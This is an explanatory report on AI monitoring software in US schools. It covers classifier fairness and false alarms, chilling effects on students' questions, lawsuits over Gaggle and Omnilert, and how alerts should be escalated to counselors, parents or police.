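Some consequences are also harder to undo than others. A principal can cancel a mistaken suspension, but a school can't undo telling parents that their child is gay. A self-harm alert that quotes a boy's message about his boyfriend outs him, whether or not he was in danger. In CDT's survey, 70% of LGBTQ+ students said a school that learns of a student's sexuality should tell no one, while about a quarter of parents thought it should tell the student's parents.

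Laird and colleagues found that 17% of teachers said their school or district shared data such as grades, attendance and discipline records with immigration enforcement. A mistaken disciplinary record that would be a nuisance for other students could therefore be far more serious for students from immigrant families.

### Does threat assessment narrow racial gaps?

A structured process might reduce bias by making staff ask the same questions about every student. The University of Virginia's *School Threat Assessment and Discipline*, a review of work published up to about 2021, reports several studies in which racial and ethnic gaps in discipline were small or absent among students who had received a threat assessment. Nearly all of these studies were done in Virginia, but one of three Colorado districts also found no gaps by race, ethnicity or disability.

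However, these studies compare students whom schools have already referred, and schools refer some groups at higher rates, such as Black students in Virginia. The review also cites studies in which schools referred students in special education more often, but any differences in their discipline afterward were small or not statistically significant.

Equal treatment after referral doesn't cancel out unequal referral. Suppose a school refers 10 of 1,000 Black students and 5 of 1,000 white students, then suspends 40% of those referred in each group. It has suspended four Black students and two white ones. If the school referred some of the Black students for milder threats, suspending the same share of both groups would also treat Black students more harshly after referral.

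The evidence is still encouraging, because the process ends with equal suspension rates rather than adding another gap. But, like the research on violence, it comes mostly from the Virginia model's developers. Software alerts could make referrals fairer by catching threats from students whom teachers tend to excuse, or less fair by adding the classifier's dialect errors to the school's existing errors.

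### Why a classifier can't be fair in every sense

A school could define fairness as equal false positive rates, so that harmless students in every group are equally likely to be flagged, or as equal positive predictive values, so that an alert is equally likely to be right whichever group the student belongs to. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier generally can't provide both.

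Suppose that among 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys, 18% of the girls and 11% of the boys have seriously considered suicide, which are the CDC's 2025 rates. Suppose also that a classifier flags 80% of the students who have considered it and 10% of those who haven't, for both sexes.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Have seriously considered suicide | 180 | 110 |
| Correctly flagged | 144 | 88 |
| Falsely flagged | 82 | 89 |
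| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 50% |

The classifier has the same sensitivity and false positive rate for boys and girls, but its alerts about boys are wrong considerably more often. If the school reduced false alarms about boys from 89 to 50 without losing any correct flags, 64% of the alerts about boys would be correct. The false positive rate would then be about 6% for boys and still 10% for girls, so a girl who was fine would be nearly twice as likely to get a false alarm as a boy who was fine.

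If the school keeps both false positive rates at 10%, it cannot make the alerts equally reliable by raising the share that are correct for boys to the girls' 64%. With 89 false alarms, that would require about 156 correct flags, but only 110 boys are at risk. The school could instead lower the girls' share to the boys' 50%, which would mean flagging only about 81 of the 180 girls at risk. The software would then pass both fairness tests but miss the other 99 girls, more than half of those who needed help.

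The conflict follows from Bayes' rule. If two groups have different base rates but the same false positive rate, a flag is equally likely to be correct in both only if the classifier's sensitivity differs between them by exactly enough to compensate. Otherwise, the conflict disappears only when the base rates are equal or the classifier raises no false alarms.

So a gap in one measure doesn't prove that the classifier is biased, and a match in one measure doesn't prove that it is fair. For each group, a school or its vendor should track:

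- how many messages the software scans per student
- how many false alarms there are per 1,000 students
- what share of alerts turn out to be real
- how many real cases the software misses
- what staff did after each alert, and at what time of day

If staff record how each alert turned out, a district can get all of these except the misses from its own logs. To estimate misses, it would need another source, such as counselors' records of students whose crises came to light in another way. The number of alerts per group will often be small. If half of a group's 40 alerts are real, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so districts may need to combine several years of data or pool data with other districts.

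Districts shouldn't log students' sexual orientation or gender identity, even to check for bias. A record of which students are gay would be the kind of list those students fear. It is safer to test the classifier on sample messages and to survey students anonymously about their own experiences. Vendors could also use sample messages to test for dialect bias. They could ask fluent speakers to write the same harmless and worrying messages in several varieties of English, run them through the classifier at the threshold schools use, and publish the false alarms and misses for each variety.

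## Do students stop asking legitimate questions when they are watched?

Monitoring may discourage students from asking legitimate questions, which is called a chilling effect. A student who wonders whether a lump is cancer, or why young men join extremist groups, may decide not to ask on a school laptop. That decision leaves no alert or log entry, so counts of false alarms and misses, which cover only what students typed, don't include it.

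Schools intend monitoring to deter misuse, such as having ChatGPT write an essay or draft a threat. But deterring misuse and chilling legitimate questions can look the same in a district's data. Suppose flags for self-harm fall by half after a district announces that it scans chats. Students may have stopped joking about suicide or stopped asking for help.

### Why being watched might silence people

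*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) describes two main theories of chilling effects. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people stay silent because they fear punishment and can't be sure the legal process will recognize their innocence. Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, argues more broadly that people who don't expect to be prosecuted may still conform because they don't want to be labeled deviant or because they worry that a record of what they read will leak.

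Fear, uncertainty and conformity could all discourage students from asking legitimate questions. In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made in a school chat. Lurye reports that, according to the girl's mother, she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Classmates who heard about it had good reason to be careful about writing anything that mentioned killing, including a question for a history essay. Uncertainty adds to the fear, because students rarely know which words the software flags or who reads the flagged messages. Even a student who expects no punishment may not want the assistant principal to see a question about sex.

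The causes matter because each has a different remedy. A school could reduce fear by promising not to punish students for what they ask, and reduce uncertainty by explaining what it flags and who sees the alerts. If students simply don't want to be seen, neither promise nor explanation would help much, and the school would have to monitor less.

### What students say

The best-known figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021), based on a survey of 420 students in grades 9 to 12. CDT asked similar questions in 2022. The table shows the share who agreed, among students who said their school monitors them (348 in 2022).

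| Because of monitoring, the student... | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| does not share true thoughts or ideas online | 58% | 48% |
| is more careful about online searches | 80% | 78% |

The ten-point fall in the first row is statistically significant, but it doesn't necessarily mean that students were getting used to monitoring. The wording of the statement changed from the student's activity "is being monitored" in 2021 to "may be monitored" in 2022, as quoted by Education Week (2022), and it isn't obvious how that would affect the answers. The 2021 survey also followed a year in which many students did their schoolwork at home, often on school laptops.

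The wording is a problem in both years. Few people share all their true thoughts on a school account, so a student could agree with the first statement without ever having dropped a legitimate question. The statement about searches is an even weaker measure of chilling, because a student who has only stopped looking for unblocked games could truthfully report being "more careful". Each statement also gives monitoring as the reason, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys.

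Some groups reported holding back more than others in 2022. Among students with learning differences, 60% said they didn't share their true thoughts, compared with 45% of other students. The figure was 56% for boys and 42% for girls. It was 67% for students with physical disabilities, but only 48 of them answered, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way. CDT also found more self-censorship among students whose school had disciplined them. These students may have learned to fear the software, or monitoring may be deterring them from breaking the rules again, but the survey question doesn't separate these explanations.

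CDT asked teachers more directly about legitimate inquiry. Two-thirds agreed that students who know about monitoring are less likely to visit websites that might help them, such as pages about coming out or finding mental health support. Teachers know their students, but they can't easily tell when a student decides not to search for something.

Penney also cites a large body of research in which people express strong concerns about privacy but behave as if they had few, so surveys could exaggerate chilling. A better survey would ask whether, in the past month, monitoring had stopped the student from looking up a question they wanted answered, what the question was about, and whether they found the answer some other way.

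### How a false alarm can cause chilling

Interviews with parents give a better idea of how chilling can start. For *Beyond the Screen* (Thakur, Grant-Chapman and Laird, 2023), a research firm interviewed 20 parents of public high school students who had direct experience with monitoring. Several said their children had changed what they wrote to classmates and teachers or what they looked at online.

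In one case, the software wrongly flagged a twelfth-grader's search for a research project as a sign of suicide risk. His parent said he was humiliated and quoted him as saying "now I'm afraid to talk [or] type anything in". Another parent said their child had become less likely to speak in class after a flag. These accounts suggest that false alarms can cause chilling, but they can't show how common it is because they come from parents and cover a small group chosen because monitoring had affected them.

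If students stop asking legitimate questions when they are watched, a classifier's errors affect more students than those it flags. In the earlier example, a specificity of 99.99% per message still gave 18% of harmless students at least one false flag a year. If the school followed up every flag, a student with five close friends would have a 63% chance that at least one of those friends had been called in over a false flag that year, assuming the errors were independent. Students might reasonably conclude that it is safest not to type anything personal.

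### What happened to Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

Behavioral data avoid the weaknesses of surveys. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden that revealed mass online surveillance by the US government and its allies. Penney used the publicity as a natural experiment. If surveillance discourages people from looking things up, they should have read fewer Wikipedia articles on topics that might look suspicious after the leaks.

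Penney selected 48 articles, such as those on car bombs and the Taliban, that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list. To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney had 415 people recruited online rate each one, for instance on whether they would delete their browser history after reading about it. The traffic data covered the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014.

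The method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line before June 2013 and another after it:

views in month t = a + b × t + c × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + d × (months since June 2013)

Here a is the starting level, b is the monthly trend before the leaks, c is the sudden change, and d is the change in the trend. Simply comparing the averages before and after the leaks would mix these together.

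Across all 48 articles, traffic immediately dropped by more than 30%, but wars in Gaza had caused enormous spikes in views of the Hamas article. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and the trend changed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

Some of the drop had nothing to do with terrorism, since traffic to Wikipedia as a whole fell too. Penney therefore compared the 30 most sensitive articles in the sample with articles less likely to worry readers.

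| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 most sensitive terrorism articles | −26% |
| 23 articles on domestic security | −19% |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | −2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Traffic to the terrorism articles fell by 24 percentage points more than traffic to the infrastructure articles, 11 more than traffic to Wikipedia as a whole and only 7 more than traffic to the domestic security articles. In the text, Penney calls the drop for domestic security statistically insignificant, but the paper's appendix gives a p-value of 0.01, which normally counts as significant. After a correction for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the next, that drop shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the drop for the terrorism articles remained at 25%.

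The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's care but points out that it counted only desktop page views, which mobile views were gradually replacing. This shift could explain part of a slow decline, but not a sudden drop. News events may be a bigger problem. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have sent readers to articles on terrorism and homemade bombs shortly before the leaks, in which case some of the drop in June was a return to normal.

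Penney acknowledges that the study had no true control group and that readers may have found the same information elsewhere. The page counts also don't show which country readers were in.

An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker applied the same idea to Google searches. According to Penney's summary, searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by a statistically significant 5% after June 2013. Their data ended that December, so they couldn't show whether the effect lasted. The two studies make it likely that publicity about surveillance reduced some lawful reading, but the true effect could easily be several times smaller than Penney's headline figures.

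### From adults to students

CDT's 58% and the 5% fall in Google searches can both be accurate, because the first is the share of students who said they held back and the second is a share of searches. If 58% of students each dropped one in ten of their sensitive questions, the total number of such questions would fall by about 6%.

Students might react more strongly than the adults in these studies. Very few Wikipedia readers had reason to expect a government agent to ask them about an article, whereas a school alert typically names the student and can lead to a meeting the same day. Students might also react less, because many have used monitored devices for years and may have stopped thinking about the monitoring. Neither traffic study covers chatbots, and CDT asked about online activity in general, so these studies don't establish how students behave when they talk to an AI.

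An experiment could measure this without leaving anyone unprotected. A company that makes chatbots for schools could keep the same safety monitoring for everyone and randomly vary the notice each class sees. Some classes would get the usual vague statement that the school may monitor activity. Others would learn exactly what leads to an alert, who reads it and what never leads to punishment. Researchers could then compare how often students asked about health, sexuality or distress. A higher rate with the detailed notice would suggest that uncertainty about the monitoring discourages these questions.

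The experiment would miss students who avoid the school's chatbot altogether, so the researchers would also need an anonymous survey.

### Which questions might disappear?

Students are most likely to stop asking questions that embarrass them or resemble misuse, including questions about health. A student may ask a chatbot about contraception, an eating disorder or a friend's drug use because asking an adult feels impossible.

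Students who ask about sexuality also risk being outed. One parent told Thakur and colleagues that a school had questioned their ninth-grader about his searches for LGBTQ+ content. The boy had loved school but came to dread it. A student who saw that happen might well decide not to look up anything on the subject.

Schoolwork can be affected too. Another ninth-grader was researching racism in the United States when the software flagged what he was reading, and he had to tell the principal whether he held racist beliefs. A tenth-grader ran into trouble while researching an essay on the pros and cons of the Defense of Marriage Act, a federal law that denied recognition to same-sex marriages. A history student studying why people joined the Nazi party has to read what the Nazis said. If that looks risky, the student can choose an easier topic, and the teacher will probably never know why.

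The most serious chilling effect might be on students' first attempts to tell someone about their distress. The student who asked a chatbot to help draft an email to their mother about suicidal thoughts may have gotten help sooner because of the alert. But another student who expects the school to read the draft might never start it, and then neither their mother nor the school would find out. Rephrasing a question can get around a chatbot's mistaken refusal, but it doesn't help a student who is afraid to ask.

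### When the questions move to a phone

Students who avoid the school laptop don't necessarily stop asking. Many can use their own phone, where the school's software usually can't see what they type. For the student, moving to a phone is much better than silence, because they still get an answer. For the school, it means that the classifier misses more of the students it is meant to find:

effective sensitivity = sensitivity × share of students in danger who still type where the software can see

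The table shows what happens in the hypothetical district if some of its 10 students in danger move to their phones while everyone else carries on as before.

| Students in danger who move to a phone | Effective sensitivity | Average number correctly flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9.0 | 8% |
| 2 of 10 | 72% | 7.2 | 7% |
| 4 of 10 | 54% | 5.4 | 5% |
| 6 of 10 | 36% | 3.6 | 3% |
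| 8 of 10 | 18% | 1.8 | 2% |

The district still gets about 100 false alarms in every row. If harmless students moved to their phones at the same rate, false alarms would fall too, and 8% of alerts would still be real. But the classifier would miss just as many students in danger.

Students with something to hide have the strongest reason to avoid monitored laptops. A student who is seriously planning violence, or who doesn't want anyone to prevent a suicide attempt, is more likely to do so than one writing a horror story. A vendor's accuracy test wouldn't reveal this problem, because the classifier could still flag 90% of the dangerous messages it receives. The counselor in Vancouver, Washington, who said students find workarounds was describing this problem.

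The available data aren't enough to fill in the right row of the table. A district could get a rough idea by asking students anonymously which device they would use for a question about self-harm. Students without their own phone or laptop can't switch to a personal device, so they have to either ask while being watched or not ask.

### A school laptop is not a diary

Defenders of monitoring reply that students have no reason to expect privacy on a device the school owns. Responding to an essay by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, Lightspeed's chief of staff said that monitoring district devices to keep students safe is legally required as well as "the right thing to do". The ownership argument doesn't depend on the broad reading of the federal law that this legal claim requires. Employers monitor work computers, and teachers have always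 been able to read what students write in class.

Many students accept being monitored. In CDT's 2022 survey, only 29% agreed that it is unfair for schools to monitor how students use school devices. Two-thirds were comfortable with monitoring that looks for a mental health crisis, and 78% with monitoring for an urgent threat to others. On school devices, 71% were comfortable with monitoring during school hours, but only 30% of those asked about monitoring at all times were comfortable with it.

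Some students may want an adult to notice them, like the one in Highline who wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them. An alert may be a relief to a student who can't bring themselves to start the conversation. Thakur and colleagues found that parents of bullied children appreciated the software but worried about how schools handled the incidents.

These are good arguments for allowing some monitoring, but they don't show that it has no chilling effect. A student can consider monitoring fair and still ask fewer questions because of it. The comparison with an employer is also weak for students who have no other computer, since the school laptop may be their only private way to look something up at home. Students also can't use a rule to judge which questions are safe if they don't know about it, and fewer than half of those who remembered signing a form for their device recalled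 that it explained how the school would track them online.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over its use of the student-monitoring software Gaggle. They allege that the district violated the First Amendment's protections for speech and the press and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The Lawrence High School student newspaper, The Budget (2025), reports that the complaint cites cases in which Gaggle flagged and seized art and journalism students' work. The district denies violating students' rights, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*.

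American courts have been skeptical of claims based on chilling alone. In *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 case that Penney describes, the Supreme Court ruled that people who felt chilled by Army surveillance also had to show a specific harm or the threat of one. In 2013, the court dismissed a challenge to National Security Agency surveillance as too speculative. The Lawrence students do allege a specific harm, because they say the software took their work. They also say the district agreed to exempt student journalists from monitoring but never did so. Sources may stop talking to student reporters if administrators can read the reporters' notes.

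In spring 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil allowed the constitutional claims against the district to continue, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, because the district no longer monitors them, and removed the school board and two administrators from the case. ManagedMethods, the district's new software, does nearly the same thing as Gaggle, so Vratil rejected the district's argument that the switch should end much of the dispute.

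The students have already won a related dispute over public records. Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith when it delayed answering their requests, and in July she ordered it to pay them about $113,000 in legal fees and costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). The constitutional claims are still undecided. A jury trial is scheduled for January 2027, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026).

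### The Knight Institute's records suit

The Knight Institute filed the other lawsuit in March 2025 against the Grapevine-Colleyville school district in Texas, seeking records of how it monitors students' devices. The district had refused to release the keywords and websites it monitors or blocks, arguing that disclosure would expose its network to security threats. The institute replied that the district had given no basis for that fear.

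On March 12, 2026, the trial court ruled for the district without holding a trial, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District* page lists the case as concluded.

Keeping the exact keywords secret makes the software harder to evade, but it also leaves students guessing about what they can safely ask. A district could keep the list secret and still publish the categories it looks for, examples of questions that don't lead to alerts, and the job titles of the people who read the alerts. A student writing about the Nazis would then know whether the research was likely to get them sent to the principal.

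## How should an alert reach someone who can act on it?

A student who jokes about killing a classmate may end up talking with a counselor or spending a night in a cell. The outcome often depends on escalation, the steps by which an alert passes from software to reviewers, school staff, parents or police.

### Where escalation has gone wrong

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends who teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Lurye reports that police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, they couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

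The process failed at finding out what she meant. A Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to immediately tell the police about any threat of mass violence against a school. An administrator who takes "immediately" literally has little time to read the earlier messages or talk to the girl. But the law doesn't explain everything that followed, because her message didn't mention a school and a duty to report doesn't require anyone to jail the person who made the threat. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended, which is to catch problems before they become police matters.

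In Florida, the alert went to the wrong person first. On September 26, 2025, a 13-year-old at Southwestern Middle School in DeLand asked ChatGPT "How to kill my friend in the middle of class", according to a Volusia County sheriff's statement relayed by Suggest. Gaggle immediately alerted the campus police officer, according to Euronews' *Florida teenager arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill his friend* (2025). The boy said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him, but police arrested him and took him to jail. The sheriff's office called it "Another 'joke' that created an emergency on campus", according to Gizmodo. A counselor or assistant principal could have questioned the boy and his friend first, with the officer close by.

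A year later, police in the same county arrested a 15-year-old girl who had allegedly typed "how to kill the president" and "im just kidding" on her school laptop (Frigerio, 2026, *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president'*). A monitoring program had flagged the threat, according to WFTV's *Mainland High student arrested for typing threat against Donald Trump* (2026). Threatening a president is a federal crime, so a school has less freedom to handle such a message itself.

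Polk County, Florida, is harder to judge. Its nearly 500 Gaggle alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Some of those students may have been in grave danger, but Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and damaging. The public figures don't include how many of the 72 were in danger, or how they were doing months later. If clinicians found 60 of them at serious risk, the district's process was probably working well, but if they found 10, it was hurting far more students than it helped.

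The best-documented failure involves cameras rather than text. Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, which scans camera footage for guns. On the evening of October 20, 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while waiting for a ride home. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

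| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

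Allen and three friends sued in November 2026. They say at least six police cars pulled up and officers, several with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched all four boys (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

The review worked and took two minutes, but the cancellation didn't reach everyone who could act on the alert. The state's education inspector general found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image, which could hide the cancellation message. The district says it sends principals these alerts only for awareness, but this principal acted on one.

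### How much can a second check achieve?

The hypothetical district's classifier produced 9 real alerts and 100 false ones. Suppose a reviewer reads all of them and keeps 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. About 8 real alerts and 10 false ones remain, so the share of alerts that are real rises from 8% to 45%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The reviewer is nine times as likely to keep a real alert as a false one, so the review multiplies the classifier's likelihood ratio of 90 by 9. The odds that a kept alert is real become 810 to 999. The review also lowers overall sensitivity to 81% (90% of 90%), so the district now misses about two of its 10 students in danger instead of one.

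A second reviewer with the same skill would raise the share to 88%, but only if the two reviewers' errors were independent. The table shows this result and some less favorable ones. The percentages are illustrative.

| Who checks the alerts | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| One reviewer who keeps 90% of real and 10% of false alerts | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
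| A second, equally good reviewer with independent errors | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |
| A second reviewer who dismisses only 3 of the 10 remaining false alerts | 7.3 | 7 | 51% |
| One tired reviewer who keeps 70% of real and 20% of false alerts | 6.3 | 20 | 24% |
| One reviewer afraid of blame who keeps 98% of real and 50% of false alerts | 8.8 | 50 | 15% |

Reviewers who read the same words rarely make independent errors. The ten false alerts that got past the first reviewer are the most convincing, such as a farewell letter from a short story, and they will probably convince the second reviewer too. New information, such as the assignment or a conversation with the student, would help much more than another reader.

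Reviewer fatigue is a problem because there is so much to read. Gaggle's reviewers looked at more than 8.7 million items in 2024–25. At one minute each, that is about 145,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for roughly 80 people. A reviewer who dismisses 17 of every 18 items may start to skim and dismiss a real case, or may start forwarding anything that contains an alarming word.

Fear of blame encourages reviewers to forward alerts rather than dismiss them. A reviewer who dismisses an alert may have to explain that decision to the family and a court if the student dies, whereas somebody else usually deals with the consequences of a forwarded false alarm. A district can reduce this pressure by telling reviewers how each alert turned out and by counting false alarms against them as well as misses.

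Even after a strict check, most alerts may need no emergency response. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged in Baltimore County. Yet fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flags would reach the schools, and fewer than four would need the police. Some of the other alerts involved replica guns or objects worth a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes.

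Reviewing alerts cannot catch a threat that the software never flags. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to detect the attacker's handgun.

### What should reviewers see before they learn the name?

The software could withhold the student's name until a reviewer has read the text and decided that someone should act. In the example, the school would then never learn the names of about 90 students who were wrongly flagged.

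A flag can affect how staff treat a student even after they know it was wrong. In *The Privacy and Equity Implications of Using Self-Harm Monitoring Technologies*, guidance from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, Collins, Park and colleagues (2021) warn that stigma around mental illness can lead to unfair treatment of flagged students. Hiding the student's name helps guard against this, but the reviewer then can't know whether the student's counselor is already worried about them. A two-stage review would solve most of this problem. An outside reviewer could read the conversation without the name, then pass it to a counselor who sees both the conversation and the name.

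Collins and colleagues found that some products skip the first stage and email an administrator. The counselor interviewed by the National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC, 2025) favors Bark partly because it combines AI with human reviewers. A district should ask whether those reviewers see the student's name and how much of the conversation they can read.

The Tennessee message is alarming on its own, but much less so when read after the teasing that preceded it. Reviewers therefore need to see the messages before and after the flagged one, and to know whether the student deleted the text. At an arts school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Lightspeed's software caught it anyway, and a student journalist told Lurye that "they were taken away like five minutes later". A student who deletes a threat may have reconsidered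 it or may want to hide it, so someone should ask why they deleted it.

Giving reviewers more context also means letting them see more of a student's private life. Collins and colleagues point out that a student researching Sylvia Plath, who died by suicide, might make the same searches as a student with depression. A reviewer could tell them apart by reading a month of browsing history, but that would be a large intrusion to settle a question the student could answer in a minute. A sensible default is to show reviewers the flagged conversation and the current assignment, and to require a written reason for anything more.

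Someone should also check whether the account's owner wrote the message. In March 2026, the Volusia sheriff's office said that an 11-year-old had used another student's school account to send shooting threats to seven teachers, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *3 Volusia County students, ages 11-13, arrested for alleged school shooting threats*. The account's owner could easily have been arrested by mistake.

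### Who should get the alert, and how fast?

A possible suicide risk should go first to someone trained to assess it. Collins and colleagues note that teachers and administrators usually aren't licensed to do this. A counselor can start with a validated set of questions instead of guessing from a chat log. NBCC's example is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, whose short version has two to six questions. A threat to someone else should go to the school's threat assessment team, which has procedures for interviewing the student and protecting the intended victim.

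Many schools don't have enough qualified people to respond to alerts. Collins and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by the American Civil Liberties Union that millions of students attend schools with no counselor, nurse, psychologist or social worker. Collins and colleagues advise districts to have mental health staff and a response plan in place before they buy the software. That is good advice, because an alert that nobody can properly answer will tend to end up with the police.

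RAND's report, as summarized by District Administration, similarly recommends a consistent process that coordinates counselors, safety staff, IT staff and school leaders, with limited reliance on the police. It also recommends involving parents and health care providers in deciding who learns of an alert. Not everyone involved needs to receive every alert, though. One named person should be responsible for each alert, with one named backup, and anyone else who gets a copy should know that they must not act on it alone.

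Nights, weekends and holidays are harder to cover. A school year of 180 seven-hour days contains 14% of the hours in a year. Students type less at 3 a.m. than at noon, but a large share of alerts can still arrive when school is closed. A district that monitors students around the clock therefore needs staff who can respond at any hour.

An on-call counselor could manage 18 reviewed alerts a year, or one or two a month, but 109 unreviewed ones would be much harder. Small districts could share an on-call team. Many states also have anonymous tip lines where trained staff evaluate reports and escalate the urgent ones, and those staff might be able to take school alerts at night. If a district can't arrange any of this, it should consider turning monitoring off after hours. Otherwise, an alert may sit unread until Monday, or a police officer who has never met the student may have to respond.

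Each type of alert also needs a time limit. Baltimore County's reviewers needed two minutes, so a second check doesn't have to cause a dangerous delay. A district might allow ten minutes for a message about dying tonight and until the next school day for a gloomy poem that mentions no plan. If the first person doesn't respond in time, the alert should go to the backup. If it went automatically to the police instead, armed officers could be sent to a student just because a counselor's phone battery had died.

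Sending fewer trivial alerts would help staff meet these limits. Collins and colleagues warn that flagging broad categories such as profanity can make serious cases harder to find. A district can discourage swearing without putting profanity alerts in the same queue as suicide alerts.

### When should the school call the police?

If a student is on the way to school with a gun, the school's officer should know before anyone schedules an interview. In September 2025, a 15-year-old at Deltona High School in Volusia County typed a threat to bring a gun to school and shoot another student. Gaggle immediately notified the school's deputy, and officers detained the boy before he got on the bus home, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *2 Florida students accused of school threats blamed them on bullying*. He admitted writing the threat and said he was upset because others were picking on him.

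The police can also find things that a counselor can't. Another Volusia student, aged 11, said his threats were "all a joke". MCAC's *Volusia 11-year-old arrested for making shooting threats; weapons, kill list found* reports that deputies recovered knives, swords and airsoft guns, and that the sheriff said the boy had written a list of names and targets. FOX 35 Orlando's March 2026 report also describes how detectives recovered text messages in which a 13-year-old boy and another suspect discussed a plan. Nobody at the school could have searched a home or demanded those messages from a phone.

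A call to the police can decide what happens to a student before anyone has assessed the danger. In Florida, a written threat to kill is a felony. FOX 35 Orlando's *2 Taylor High School students arrested for threats to kill* reports that deputies arrested two students over a group chat in which one said he was bringing an AK-47 to school, even though the deputies had confirmed that he had no access to a firearm. People had reported that chat through a tip line, but the same law applies when software finds the threat. In a state like Florida, the threshold for telling the police may in practice be close to the threshold for an arrest.

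Mandatory reporting laws help when a principal may want to keep a threat quiet to protect the school's reputation, or when a team underestimates one, as even trained teams can. But such laws make more sense for threats that a person has heard and found worrying. Software that scans every message finds far more text that might count as a threat, so the same duty can produce many more reports. If the hypothetical district's alerts were all about violence and it reported each one immediately, the police would receive reports on 100 harmless students, compared with 10 if the district did a good second check first. Legislators could keep the duty to report but define a threat more carefully, and give schools a short, fixed time to read the conversation and speak to the student.

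Where the law allows, a reasonable rule would be to call the police immediately if a student may have a weapon or be about to use one, or if a student who seems to be in immediate danger can't be found. In other cases, trained staff should talk to the student first. The caller should tell the police that the report began with software and what staff have confirmed so far, because the police should respond differently if they hear that a student typed something an hour ago and staff haven't spoken to him than if they hear that he has a gun.

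A school's rule covers only the alerts that pass through the school. Another girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story, and Snapchat's detection software flagged it. The company alerted the FBI, and she was arrested on school grounds within hours, her lawyer told Lurye. OpenAI's referrals can also reach the police without going through a school.

### When should parents find out?

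If a counselor believes a student is in danger, the school should normally tell a parent the same day, and sooner if the student is at home. A parent can sit with the student, lock up medicine or a gun, and explain what has been going on. The school should also tell parents before the police question their child, unless waiting would put someone at risk.

There are exceptions. If the student wrote about abuse at home, calling the parents first could make things worse, and child protection staff may need to take over. If the message reveals that the student is gay, the counselor can tell the parents about the danger without quoting the message. If a reviewer dismisses an alert before anyone learns the student's name, the school has nobody to call.

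A counselor who calls a parent about an alert should explain what the student said in person, whether the risk seems urgent, and where the family can get an appointment. Collins and colleagues warn that a parent who learns only that software has flagged their child may have no idea what to do next.

### How should a cancellation travel?

In Baltimore County, the original alert was easier to see than its correction. A cancellation should go out on the same channel as the alert and replace it on the screen instead of arriving as a separate text. The inspector general recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app so that everyone sees them in the same format, that the district review how many people receive them, and that training take place twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before activating the system, but it provided no attendance logs, so investigators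 couldn't verify this.

*Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, makes more demanding recommendations. The group represents the four students, so it isn't neutral, but its proposals closely match what went wrong. Cancellations would appear automatically in the police dispatch system, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending officers, and officers would know that the call began with an AI alert. Nobody could override a cancellation without the designated reviewers' agreement.

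The last rule needs an exception for new evidence. A principal who sees a gun through the window should call 911 whatever the software's status screen shows. But if the only evidence is the original image, which the reviewers have already considered, the principal should call them first.

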